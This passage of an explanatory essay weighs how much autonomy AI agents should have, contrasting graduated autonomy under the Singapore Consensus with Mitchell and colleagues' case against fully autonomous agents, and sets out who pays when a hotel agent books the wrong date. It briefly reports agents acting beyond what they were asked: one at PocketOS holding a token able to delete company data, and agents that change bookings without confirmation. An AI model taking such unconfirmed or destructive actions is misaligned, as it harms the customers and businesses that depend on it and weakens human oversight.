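Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In October 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position for a revision of the GDPR and other EU digital rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing article applies until they and the European Parliament agree on a final text.

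### Earned autonomy or a ceiling

Neither law settles how much an agent should do alone. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose more than 100 contributors include AI companies, government institutes and academics, notes that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. Its companion report on agents recommends placing human decisions at points chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Under what the report calls graduated autonomy, an agent earns the right to act with fewer approvals by proving reliable. The means of stopping the agent must always stay outside its control.

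In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from models that only produce text to these agents, and argue that the risks to people grow with each step. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

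The two positions are closer than they sound, because Mitchell and her colleagues also accept agents that work within limits without approval of every action. A shopping agent with a card limited to $10 and no approval prompt would be unsupervised but not fully autonomous in their sense. The two sides disagree about whether a good record can ever justify removing the remaining limits.

An agent's record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent makes 300 bookings without a mistake, the hotel can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flawless bookings, and the count would have to restart with each new version of the model. The record also covers only the conditions the agent has worked in. Summer Yue, a listed contributor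 to the Consensus, trusted OpenClaw with her real inbox after weeks of success on a small one.

But the case for a ceiling on autonomy also has a gap. Even if risk rises with autonomy when all else is equal, agents rarely differ only in autonomy, and their permissions can matter more. The agent at PocketOS had a routine task, but its token could delete the company's data, which made it more dangerous than a much freer agent would have been in a sealed test environment. Mitchell and her colleagues' argument is strongest where nobody can list the possible harms in advance, because nobody can then write limits to contain them.

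For a hotel, graduated autonomy is the more useful rule, provided that it relaxes the approvals and keeps the coded limits.

### The wrong Saturday

If a guest wanted a booking for the 12th but has one for the 19th, responsibility depends on whose software made the change and whether the guest saw it before it went through.

| | The hotel's model fills in the form and the guest confirms | The hotel's agent changes the booking without asking | The guest's own agent changes the booking without asking |
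|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could have stopped it** | The guest | Nobody at that moment; the hotel could have required confirmation | Nobody at that moment; the agent's maker or the guest could have required confirmation |
| **Who is likely to get the blame** | The guest | The receptionist on duty | The guest |
| **Who probably pays** | The guest, unless the hotel misled them | The hotel | The guest, who may have a claim against the agent's maker |

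If the date on the form was easy to see, the guest's click is good evidence of agreement. But if the assistant wrote "You're all set for this Saturday" above a form showing a different date, 19 December, the hotel would be in a similar position to Air Canada, since it could hardly expect guests to check one part of the screen against another.

If the agent belongs to the hotel, the guest never agreed to the 19th, so the original booking is arguably still valid. The hotel chose to let the agent act without asking and is in the best position to prevent the next mistake, which is a good reason for it to bear the cost.

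The guest is worst off when their own agent made the change. The hotel accepted it in good faith, and the agent's maker may have limited its liability in its terms of service. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wasted hotel night.

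Article 14 does not apply to any of these cases, because booking hotel rooms is not a high-risk use. Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply either, since a wrong date is annoying and perhaps expensive but much less serious than losing one's livelihood. For the mistakes that agents are most likely to make for ordinary customers, who pays depends on contract and consumer law, and the EU's rules on human oversight have little bearing.

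If a hotel used an agent to decide which receptionist to dismiss over complaints, that would be an employment decision, so Article 14 of the EU AI Act would require effective human oversight of a new system from December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts the hotel from leaving the dismissal to software, and that restriction would still apply if a manager signed whatever the agent proposed.
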